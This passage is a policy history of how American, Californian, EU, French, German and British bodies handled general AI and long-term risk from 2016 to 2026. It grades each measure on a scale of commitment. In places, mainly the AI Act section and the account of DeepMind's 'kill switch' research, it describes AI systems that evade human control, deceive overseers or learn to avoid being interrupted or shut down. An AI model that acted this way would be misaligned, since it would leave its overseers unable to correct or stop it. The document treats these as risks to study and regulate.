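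The first half of the Senate definition closely follows the White House definition of 2016. The drafters then added emotional and social behaviour, which makes the definition harder to meet. A machine that did all the mental work of a hospital but was very bad at comforting a patient's family might count as general AI under the White House definition but not under the Senate's.

The bill's definition of general AI also covers only "notional" and "future" systems, so it could be read to exclude any machine that actually exists. The bill defines narrow AI by specific applications, such as translation or self-driving vehicles. A chatbot that translates, writes code and gives tax advice, all somewhat worse than a good professional, fits neither definition. The bill would create an advisory committee that could revise both definitions. A lawyer writing in Mondaq's *Everything Is Not Terminator*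 thought the distinction between narrow and general AI was "nice but unnecessary", since general AI was not going to happen any time soon.

The committee would have had 19 voting members, from universities, companies, civil society and labour organisations, and 540 days to report. It would have advised the commerce secretary on the development of both general and narrow AI. The bill's list of subjects included competitiveness, jobs, education, bias, privacy and rural communities, but not loss of control, which the committee could have considered only under "such other matters as the Advisory Committee considers appropriate".

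If passed, the act would have reached step 4 on the scale of commitment, because it named a responsible body and set a deadline. It remained a proposal, at step 3, and died in the Senate commerce committee (LegiScan, *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, 2017). Congress later created a similar advisory committee through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which defines AI but not general AI.

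### Section 238(g), clause by clause

The first definition of AI to become law in this period was in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) notes that section 238 required the defence secretary to produce a definition within a year, and that the government still had no official one. The act included a definition for use in that section in the meantime. It is very similar to the definition in the FUTURE of AI Act, which the report's April 2018 version had quoted. Both borrow from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which sorts AI by whether it thinks or acts, and whether it does so like a human or rationally.

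Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* sets out the section's five alternatives. A system has to meet only one of them.

| Clause | What it covers | Would it reach a general system? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systems that work in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that learn from data | Yes, almost certainly |
| 2 | Systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action | Yes, by definition |
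| 3 | Systems designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks | Yes, if it uses neural networks or copies people |
| 4 | Techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task, including machine learning | Only its methods |
| 5 | Systems designed to act rationally, including software agents and robots that achieve goals | Yes, if it pursues goals |

A general AI under constant supervision might fall outside the first half of the first clause, but the second half would cover it if it learned from data, as it would a spam filter that did so. Clause 2 most clearly covers general AI, because a machine that matches people at every mental task must be able to do the tasks on the list. "Human-like" describes what the task requires, so the machine doesn't have to think like a person.

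Whether clauses 3 and 5 cover a system depends on how it is designed. Engineers could in principle build a general system without using neural networks or imitating people, and clause 3 would not cover it. Clause 5 might not cover a system that only answered questions, but it describes the kind that worried Nick Bostrom, one that plans and acts to achieve a goal. Clause 4 is about methods, and "a cognitive task" could be as small as reading a postcode.

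The definition therefore covers any plausible general AI but does not single it out. Aspen Digital lists five formulations within it, and Stanford Law School found that even one clause could span several levels of its own AI taxonomy. This breadth suited the section's purpose of organising the Pentagon's work on AI. It would not have worked for a rule on general AI alone, because the rule would also have applied to spam filters. The drafters could have used the bill's separate definition of general AI but did not. Section 238 is at step 0 on the scale.

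### The National Security Commission on AI

Section 1051 of the same act, titled *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, set up an independent commission within the executive branch to review advances in AI, machine learning and associated technologies. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, has been identified as the key lawmaker behind it.

 She chaired a House armed services subcommittee on emerging threats, as the American Institute of Physics noted, and her interest was in defence research.

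NSCAI's *Final Report* summarises the commission's mandate as advising the president and Congress on how to develop AI for "national security and defense needs". The commission had to consider subjects including competitiveness, technological advantage, international trends and investment in research. The act did not mention general AI, but it left room for it by asking the commission to consider how AI might evolve and how to manage that evolution.

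Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Its members included Horvitz, Moore and the NASA scientist Steve Chien, who had testified at Cruz's hearing, and Jason Matheny, who had co-chaired the task force behind the 2016 research plan. Several commissioners therefore knew the arguments about long-term risk well.

The final report came out in March 2021 and ran to more than 700 pages, very little of it about general AI. The commissioners expected progress towards more general abilities, possibly in sudden leaps, and thought it might bring new risks. They wanted the government to monitor such advances and invest in keeping AI systems aligned with the country's goals and values. This is step 3 on the scale and close in substance to what the Obama White House had recommended. The commissioners were far more specific about money for competing with China, and wanted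 federal spending on non-defence AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

### California and the Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2015 open letter, held a conference at Asilomar, California. The participants agreed on 23 principles for AI, the last five under the heading "Longer-Term Issues". Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of California's Assembly, proposed that the state endorse them. He told Techwire that the legislature had considered AI only in a limited way, and that coming advances would shake the foundations of just about every policy area.

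His resolution, ACR 215, had 73 sponsors. According to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), it passed the Assembly on 25 June 2018, the day before the House hearing in Washington, and the Senate on 30 August. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that the Senate vote was unanimous.

The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces the full list. Under principle 22, systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Under principle 23, superintelligence "should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation. Principle 19 is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, because there is no consensus on them. Under principle 21,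 efforts to reduce catastrophic risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. A small chance of a very large harm could therefore justify a large effort to reduce it, a conclusion the White House had avoided in 2016.

No American legislature had gone this far on superintelligence, but the resolution had no legal force. A concurrent resolution expresses the opinion of both chambers and does not go to the governor for signature. The conference wrote the "must" in principle 22, and the legislators only expressed support for the principles as "guiding values". The resolution's one practical instruction was for the Assembly's clerk to send copies to Kiley. ACR 215 belongs at step 3 because it endorsed research and planning. The unanimous vote is weak evidence of conviction, since supporting the principles cost the state and its companies nothing.

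In 2023 legislators tried to pass a new resolution, ACR 96. An analysis by the California State Assembly called it "virtually identical" to Kiley's and described its principles as relevant as ever. The last action that CalMatters (2023) lists for it is a referral to the Senate's judiciary committee that August. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a binding law, SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier.

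### The White House from 2018 to 2026

Trump's officials set out their approach on 10 May 2018 at a summit on AI for American industry, to which they invited more than 100 people from companies, universities and government. There they announced the committee of agency heads that later oversaw the federal research plan. The administration's goals were to support research, train workers, remove barriers to innovation and encourage uses of AI in particular industries. None of these goals concerned general AI or long-term risk. Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, told the guests that the administration was not in the business of conquering "imaginary beasts". He was defending light regulation in general, but his words leave little doubt that he would have dismissed Bostrom's concerns.

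Trump's executive order of February 2019 instructed agencies to do much of this. They had to prioritize AI research in their budgets, share more data and computing power, and help workers gain technical skills. The White House budget office had to write guidance on regulating AI without needlessly obstructing it. The order provided no new money and did not mention general AI, so it stays at step 0.

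Joe Biden's order of October 2023 was the first to put binding duties on the companies that built the most advanced systems. Developers had to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10^26 computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests. In 2016 the White House had only asked companies to report their progress. The order did not use the term "general AI", but its definition of the models it covered included those that could evade human control through deception, which is a long-term risk even though the order did not call it one. On a strict reading the order is at step 2, because the rule did not apply to general AI as such. A looser reading would put it at step 5. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

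Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again focused on faster innovation, data centres and competition with China. It recommended the research on control and interpretability described earlier, and also that the government test the most capable systems for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It did not discuss general AI by name.

By September 2026 the president was using the stronger term "super intelligence". On 29 September, four days after Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) described the accord as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.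 These measures apply to companies building today's systems, so it is unclear from the title how much of the accord concerns superintelligence in the strict sense.

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). If Clayton's job includes overseeing the accord, the policy has a responsible official and reaches step 4. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but a company that dismissed its auditor and left the accord would not be breaking any law.

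## The European Union, France and Germany, 2016–2018

In May 2016 a draft resolution before the European Parliament warned that AI might one day threaten the survival of the human species. The resolution that the Parliament adopted nine months later left out this warning and said only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity. Some later EU documents raised the concern again, usually in a paragraph or less. France and Germany built their national strategies on narrow AI, and the EU did not adopt binding rules on the most capable models until 2024.

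### The Parliament's robotics resolution

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics in 2015, according to the Parliament's study of the project, *European civil law rules in robotics*. The group dealt mainly with civil law, especially who should pay when a robot causes damage. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through the chamber.

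Delvaux (2016) also wrote in *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". She warned that if people did not prepare for this, they might be unable to control what they had made, and perhaps also unable "to ensure the survival of the species". Both claims appear in a recital, one of the statements of reasons that precede the report's requests, and she cited no source for either.

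| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI might surpass people | Within a few decades | In the long term |
| Possible result | Loss of control, perhaps extinction | None stated |
| Human control | No general principle | People must control intelligent machines at all times |
| Research on risks | Programmes with short-term checks on results | Research into possible long-term risks and opportunities |
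| New legislation | For questions foreseeable in 10 to 15 years, with an update once robots become more autonomous than anyone can now predict | For questions foreseeable in 10 to 15 years |
| EU agency for robotics and AI | The Commission should create one | The Commission should consider one |

Delvaux softened the date herself. Parltrack's record of her amendments, *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, shows that she proposed "in a long-term perspective" instead. The record does not mark deleted words, so she may also have proposed cutting the clause about control and survival. Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian member of the conservative ECR group, reworded the warning about control to say that people might lose it "at some future point" if they did not monitor AI closely, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2015/2103(INL)*. He apparently accepted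 that the danger was possible, but he also tried to delete the proposed agency and to replace the request for legislation with one for an in-depth analysis.

The committee did cut the clause. In Delvaux (2017), *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the recital ends at "intellectual capacity". Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* gives the committee's vote as 17 to 2, with 2 abstentions. The remaining words nearly match the start of Delvaux's amended version, so she may have proposed the cut herself, but it could also have come from another member or from a compromise between the political groups. The committee also dropped the draft's promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term and a remark about robots that might become self-aware. Members seem to have been removing both hopeful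 and alarming speculation.

The plenary dispute was about jobs. The committee had suggested examining a tax on work done by robots, but the full Parliament removed this proposal. Delvaux told EU Reporter that she was disappointed with the centre-right groups for refusing to consider possible harm to the job market. The size of the majority is uncertain. EU Reporter put the vote at 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, whereas the European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Both counts of votes in favour exceed the 376, out of 751 members, required for a formal request to the Commission.

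The final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), states the danger much less plainly than the draft but is stronger on action in one respect, because it asks the Commission and the member states to stimulate research into long-term risks. It therefore reaches step 3 on the scale of commitment, while the draft stays at step 2. Even step 3 is generous, because the Parliament did not say which long-term risks it meant. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017), a foresight study that the Parliament had ordered dealt with employment, privacy, safety and liability.

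The loss of the update clause mattered more than the change of date. A law written for questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years would look ahead to between 2027 and 2032. Delvaux had wanted the Commission to revisit the subject when robots became more autonomous than anyone could predict. This condition roughly resembled the milestones that American officials were collecting at the time. The adopted resolution has no such trigger, although it asks for annual reports on developments in robotics.

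The resolution's practical safeguards were designed for robots in homes, hospitals and factories. A model licence in the annex instructs designers to include "kill switches", and a code of conduct recommends that users be able to undo a robot's last action. Both are sensible for such robots, but neither deals with a system that has a reason to prevent people from using the switch, a problem that Nick Bostrom's institute had raised with the White House. The Parliament also wanted its definition of a "smart robot" to require at least a minor physical support, which would have excluded a superintelligence running on rented servers.

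Most of the public debate was about another long-term idea, that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea. They thought it was based on an overestimate of what robots could do and would let manufacturers avoid responsibility.

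### The Commission's reply

Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, welcomed the Parliament's report but pointed out that EU law already applied to robots, and said AI's effects needed more research. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* also quoted him praising SPARC, the EU's robotics partnership with industry, which he said looked into ethical and legal questions.

The Commission replied formally on 16 May 2017, three months after the vote and just within the time limit. National Law Review summarised its plans as work on product liability and product safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. None of this concerned AI that surpassed people. The Parliament had deleted its warning about such AI, and the remaining recital contained no request for action, so the Commission had little reason to address the subject.

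The directive that the Parliament wanted never became law. The Commission proposed one on AI liability in September 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Revised product liability rules, adopted separately in 2024, treat software as a product and apply to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. The EU did not create an agency for robotics and AI either. The nearest equivalent is the AI Office, which the Commission set up internally in 2024.

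### From "human-in-command" to the Coordinated Plan

The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, discussed superintelligence in its opinion of 31 May 2017. The opinion, drafted by the Dutch lawyer Catelijne Muller, listed it last among eleven areas in which AI raised concerns for society. The other ten, including privacy, work, inequality and warfare, were mostly about present or approaching technology.

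In that passage the committee reported Stephen Hawking's fear that general AI would keep developing at a pace people could not match, and mentioned that some experts wanted a kill switch or reset button for a runaway system. It called for a "human-in-command" approach, in which machines remain machines and people keep control of them at all times. It also opposed any legal status for robots, because owners and manufacturers might take less care if the robot were liable.

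"Human-in-command" describes a result that everybody wanted, but people who worried about superintelligence doubted that anyone knew how to achieve it. The committee did not propose research on how to keep control of a machine that could outthink its operators. It did recommend conditions for development in direct response to long-term risk, which is just enough for step 3. No EU institution had to act on the opinion.

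The Commission's communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, of 25 April 2018, was the closest thing the EU had to an AI strategy, and it does not mention long-term risk from general AI. It opens by stating that AI is already part of people's lives and is not science fiction. The Commission worried mainly about low investment. It estimated that private investment in AI in 2016 had been about €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America.

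The Commission therefore raised its own research spending on AI to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, and wanted public and private investment across the EU to total at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. It also promised to help workers retrain, to publish ethics guidelines by the end of the year, and to issue guidance on the existing product liability rules. The promise on liability came directly from the part of the Parliament's resolution about robots that injure people.

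The Coordinated Plan of 7 December 2018 set out how the Commission and the member states would pursue these aims together. The Commission encouraged every country to have a national strategy by mid-2019, and the plan covered shared data, test sites, research centres and training. Its monitoring covered only investment and the uptake of AI, so a government could carry out the whole plan without considering whether the technology was becoming more general. Like the April communication, the plan is at step 0.

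The Commission could have defended leaving general AI out, since both documents covered spending and coordination over the next few years and most experts expected general AI much later. The White House had made that argument in 2016, but the Commission did not. It handed the ethical questions to an outside group, which raised long-term risk again.

### The expert group's ethics guidelines

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. Its chair was Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia. The members included Muller, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also helped found the Future of Life Institute. The group therefore included advocates of work on long-term risk, along with representatives of Google, IBM and large European manufacturers.

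The group published a draft for public comment on 18 December 2018. Most of it set out principles and practical requirements for "trustworthy AI", such as human oversight, privacy and fair treatment. A section on critical concerns then covered five subjects:

- identifying people without their consent
- AI systems that pass as human
- scoring citizens
- autonomous weapons
- "potential longer-term concerns"

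On the last of these, the group accepted that AI was still limited to particular domains and needed skilled engineers to specify its goals. Over a longer period, however, it thought more serious possibilities were conceivable, such as artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and general AI that improved itself recursively without supervision. These seemed very distant and their probability might be very small, but the harm could be very high. The group concluded that a risk-based approach should take them into account, and recommended regular assessments.

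The White House had based its reasoning on how far off the danger was, whereas the European experts started from how large it could be and concluded that someone should keep assessing it. Their conclusion is hard to object to, partly because it would require so little. They did not say who should carry out the assessments, how often, or what should happen if one showed that general AI was getting closer.

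The group told readers that it had not agreed on how far the five subjects raised concerns, and asked for their views. The disagreement extended beyond superintelligence to weapons and citizen scoring. But the long-term passage was easy to criticise because it grouped very different concerns together. Whether a machine is conscious does not determine whether it is dangerous. Metzinger had long argued that conscious machines might suffer, which is a serious ethical question but a separate one from whether people could lose control of AI. A sceptic who found talk of conscious machines fanciful had little reason to take the rest of the list more seriously.

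More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft, and the final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. They kept a brief reference to longer-term concerns and the advice to assess them regularly, but the examples moved to a footnote. There the group wrote that some people regarded general AI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness as long-term concerns, while many others thought them unrealistic. This probably described the group's own members accurately, but the footnote contains no assessment of which side had the better argument.

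Metzinger attacked the guidelines in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* the same day, saying that they ignored long-term risks and that industry had far too much influence in a group with only four ethicists. He had been one of two members asked to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and he wrote that other members had pressed to remove the phrase. This account comes from one participant, who lost the dispute. "Ignored" is also slightly too strong, since the guidelines still recommended assessments. He nevertheless considered them the best in the world at the time.

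The guidelines are at step 3. They were voluntary for companies and did not bind the Commission. When the group's mandate ended in 2020, no body had taken on the regular assessments. The group's work on near-term risk had a much clearer influence on later EU law. Its members also provided expertise to other organisations, including the OECD's expert group.

### France: two reports a year apart

French legislators examined general AI before the Commission produced a strategy. The parliamentary office for scientific and technological assessment, a joint body of both chambers, published a long report on AI in March 2017. Its rapporteurs were Claude de Ganay, a conservative deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a socialist senator. Its title called for AI that was "maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée" (controlled, useful and demystified).

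To help demystify AI, De Ganay and Gillot gave a section of the report to the "singularity" and transhumanism, the movement to enhance people with technology. They discussed the fears of Hawking, Musk and Bostrom but did not find a solid scientific basis for predictions that machines would soon escape human control. They thought exaggerated fears and hopes both hindered sensible public debate. Their first proposal was to avoid overly strict legal constraints on AI research. They also proposed a charter for AI and robotics, and a national institute to lead discussion of the ethics.

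This is step 2, as with the American congressional study of 2007, because the rapporteurs stated the danger mainly to put it in proportion. They had good reason to reject confident dates. That does not mean research on control was unnecessary, because the case for it depended on the danger being possible, and late dates were as uncertain as early ones.

Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who had recently entered parliament for Emmanuel Macron's party, published his report to the prime minister on 28 March 2018. *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* barely discusses superintelligence. It concentrates on access to data, research salaries and computing facilities, work, and four sectors in which Villani and his team thought France could compete: health, the environment, transport, and defence. Its chapter on ethics deals mostly with opaque algorithms, discrimination and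 responsibility.

The two reports had different purposes. The parliamentary office wanted to inform legislators about a subject that the press was illustrating with pictures of killer robots, so it had to discuss them. The prime minister had asked Villani for a strategy, and Villani mainly feared that France would come to depend on American and Chinese companies that controlled both the data and the talent. General AI offered him nothing that a minister could fund that year. There is no sign that he considered the long-term arguments and found them weaker than his parliamentary colleagues did.

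Macron announced €1.5 billion for AI by 2022 the day after the report appeared. The government later supported four research institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, and a pilot committee on digital ethics began work in December 2019. None of the money was for the control of general AI, so the national strategy is at step 0. In January 2025 the government created INESIA, an institute to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. It followed similar bodies in Britain and the United States, and was influenced more by the international summits that began at Bletchley than by either report.

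### Germany: building on "weak" AI

The German cabinet adopted its AI strategy on 15 November 2018. Unlike the Commission and Villani, the government addressed general AI at the start, to set it aside. It divided researchers into supporters of "strong" and of "weak" AI. It defined strong AI as matching or exceeding human intellectual abilities, and weak AI as solving specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science, using systems that can optimise themselves.

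The philosopher John Searle had used the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" in 1980 for a different distinction. He defined strong AI as the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and weak AI as the claim that a computer is only a tool for studying minds. The German definition is based on ability and is close to the American one, except that it puts general AI and superintelligence in a single category.

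The government then announced that its strategy would follow the weak approach. It listed five fields: automated proof, knowledge-based systems such as software that advises an expert, pattern recognition, robotics, and human-machine interaction. It planned to spend about €3 billion by 2025 and create at least 100 professorships. In 2020 it raised the planned spending to €5 billion.

Germany's reasons were industrial. The country had large carmakers, thousands of medium-sized engineering firms and a long record of research in robotics, and the government wanted these firms to use AI before foreign competitors did. A manufacturer that wants to predict when a bearing will fail needs a system that does that one task reliably. The government also hoped to make "AI made in Germany" a mark of quality, with high standards of data protection and safety, which are easier to meet for a product with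 a defined purpose.

The strategy did not describe strong AI as impossible or safe, but it gave no date for it, no assessment of its danger and no provision for monitoring progress, so it is at step 1. Focusing on weak AI was reasonable for a government with limited money. The weakness was the assumption that a research programme could confine itself to weak AI. OpenAI had already released the first GPT. Such language models use the mathematical methods that the strategy assigned to weak AI, but they are not made for a specific problem. By 2023 Germany had its own language-model company, Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg, whose interests helped shape the government's position on European law.

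### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would regulate AI systems according to their use. A system that ranked job applicants would be high-risk and have to meet strict requirements, whereas a spam filter would have almost none. This approach suited narrow AI, whose purpose is known when it is sold, but was poorly suited to language models, because the same model could rank applicants and write poems.

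National governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT was released. Slovenia, which chaired their negotiations in late 2021, added a provision on general-purpose systems that placed few duties on developers, and France proposed stricter ones in 2022. The governments agreed their position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release. The Parliament followed in June 2023 with obligations for what it called foundation models.

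That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules on these models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. They argued that the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology, and that strict rules would hurt Europe's own developers, such as Aleph Alpha and the French company Mistral. The negotiators reached a compromise in December. All providers of general-purpose models would have some duties, mainly to document their models and respect copyright, and providers of a smaller group of models with "systemic risk" would have more.

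A general-purpose model, under the act, displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Joe Biden's order. Engineers estimate the number of operations as roughly

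6 × number of weights × number of words or word fragments in the training text.

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the amount of text raises the figure to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it, though the resulting model may be only slightly more capable. The threshold is therefore only a convenient first filter. A provider can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

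Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act's recitals list problems of control and models that copy themselves among the possible dangers. A code of practice published in July 2025 is more explicit. Companies that sign its safety chapter must examine four risks in particular, including the risk that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Delvaux's deleted clause described much the same danger nine years earlier, but there is no evidence that anyone drafting the code had it in mind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the act also apply to companies that don't sign.

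The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order providers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early October 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only two months, which is too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

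The category of systemic risk overlaps with general AI, but general AI is defined by ability relative to people, while systemic risk depends on how a model compares with other models and how widely its effects could spread. A model can therefore have systemic risk while it is still much worse than a person at many kinds of work. The definition covers products that exist, which is a practical advantage over the American definition of "notional future" systems. If a provider released a general AI in Europe, the rules would almost certainly apply to it, but they would be the same rules that apply to a good chatbot of 2025, with none added when a model reaches human ability. Because the act never regulates general AI as such, a strict reading puts it at step 2, for its recitals on control. If a binding rule on models that might escape control is enough, it reaches step 5.

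The rules also apply largely once a model reaches the market. The act exempts research and development before release, and its recitals exclude a model that its provider uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A company that kept its most capable system in the laboratory to help design the next one might therefore have few obligations to the Commission until it sold something. Recursive self-improvement, if it happens, would probably start in such a laboratory.

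## The United Kingdom, 2016–2018

A committee in each House of Parliament examined AI in these years, and researchers worried about superintelligence advised both. Members of both committees acknowledged general AI, but neither committee asked the government to do anything specific about it. Ministers were mainly interested in building an AI industry. In 2021 they wrote for the first time that they took the risk from general AI seriously, and in 2023 they set up a public institute to test the most advanced systems.

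### What the Commons committee heard

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016, the month of AlphaGo's victory. According to its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), members chose the subject after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. They received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses.

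General AI came up in the first question of the first hearing, on 24 May. Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative chair, mentioned Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" and asked how far the technology had really got. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Nick Jennings, who represented a Royal Society working group on machine learning, replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away".

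Owen Cotton-Barratt, from Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, told the members that across several surveys, the average expert gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He admitted that people who chose to work on AI might be optimistic about it. Jennings's description of human-level AI as a long way off fits a date of 2045 better than it fits a 10 percent chance within 14 years.

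Cotton-Barratt told the members not to try to write definitive answers to the long-term questions, because it was too early. He wanted their rules for current technology to remain sound if AI became far more capable. The Future of Humanity Institute summarised this as advice not to act on an unstated assumption that AI's abilities have a clear upper limit. For instance, a rule that a doctor must check every diagnosis protects patients only as long as doctors can tell a good diagnosis from a bad one.

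He also said that too few people were studying how to verify what a learning system would do. He thought such research would be premature for most technologies, because it gets easier once there is something to test. He made an exception for AI because its effects might be so large. Researchers working on value alignment were still drawing up research agendas.

Other witnesses answered questions about control with examples from existing machines. Jim Dowd, a Labour member, asked whether the public feared an entity that people might not be able to control. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, called such fears understandable and pointed to the low accident rates of driverless cars in California. Dowd wanted a firmer basis than the claim that a poor driver is better than a bad one. He had a point, since accident rates measure how well a machine does its job and are little evidence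 of whether people could stop a much more capable machine from doing the wrong thing.

### Proposals for a standing body

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price made the most direct request for long-term work in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, his written evidence of April 2016. Price had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. He began with an estimate of the value of an "ultra-intelligent machine", made in the 1960s by the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the economy, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. But he added that the effect could be just as large and negative.

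Price thought it was still uncertain 50 years later whether the effect would be good or bad, but that the incentives had become much clearer. Nobody knew how many steps it would take to reach general AI, but each one would be commercially valuable, so companies would keep going by default. He therefore thought any single government intervention would come too early or too late. He recommended a permanent body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to monitor and advise on the long-term future of AI. Its focus had to be "explicitly on long-term issues" from the start, because short-term concerns would otherwise always take priority.

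Price's centre, the Future of Humanity Institute and two allied groups jointly suggested a "Warnock-style" commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock had led an inquiry into fertility treatment in the early 1980s that resulted in a law and a regulator. Jennings, who thought general AI was very distant, also praised the Warnock model because it had involved the public early. But a commission on general AI would have had to set rules for something nobody knew how to build, whereas Warnock's committee was dealing with a technique that had already produced babies.

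Some researchers were more interested in making ordinary systems reliable. AAAI, the main international society for AI, and UKCRC, a British committee of computing researchers, sent a joint response coordinated by Anthony Cohn of Leeds University. They considered it critical to be able to prove, test and measure a system's safety before it was used. The committee described what AI could do at the time as "specialised tricks", a phrase its members took from a lecture by Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at Sussex University.

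Google DeepMind gave the committee cautious evidence, saying that AlphaGo could not "for the moment" do anything except play Go and raising the possible use of AI in weapons. On 6 June three committee members visited the company's London offices and met two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis. They discussed games, hospitals, ethics and safety. The committee's note of the visit does not mention general AI, although building it was the company's stated aim.

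DeepMind was nevertheless doing research that bore on the problem. Members noted press reports of a "kill switch" that it was developing with Oxford academics. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute had published the underlying method that month. They asked how to stop a machine from learning to avoid interruptions. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for an hour's work outdoors and 6 for an hour indoors, but it rains half the time, and then the staff switch it off and carry it inside. If it counts the interrupted hours as failures, outdoor work earns an average of only

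0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points,

so it learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it. Some learning methods estimate what each action would earn if nobody intervened. A robot that uses one of them still values outdoor work at 10 points and has no reason to avoid the staff. Orseau and Armstrong showed that one common method already worked like this and that another could be adapted. Their result applies to machines that learn from rewards, so it doesn't show that a machine built in another way would let people stop it.

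### What the committee asked for

The committee published its report on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House report. Members wrote that general AI, "akin to human intelligence", did not yet exist, and that experts disagreed about whether it was possible and when it might arrive. They repeated a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". They also wrote that some of AI's more transformational effects might be decades away. In a press notice, WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), Tania Mathias, the interim chair, said AI had some way to go before it resembled *Star Wars*.

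The members thought it too soon for sector-wide regulation. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. It would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments" and advise on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress. The members did not explain what limiting progress would involve, though it could include banning some kinds of research.

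The members therefore accepted Price's idea of a permanent body without the condition he thought essential, an explicit focus on the long term. They did not recommend funding research into verification and value alignment, although Cotton-Barratt had given evidence of a shortage. Robotics was the only technology they wanted the government to fund, and they asked for a leadership council, a national strategy and an institute for it. The report is at step 2 on the scale of commitment because it passes on a warning about general AI. It would reach step 3 if "potential developments" included general AI, which is a reasonable reading but not the only one.

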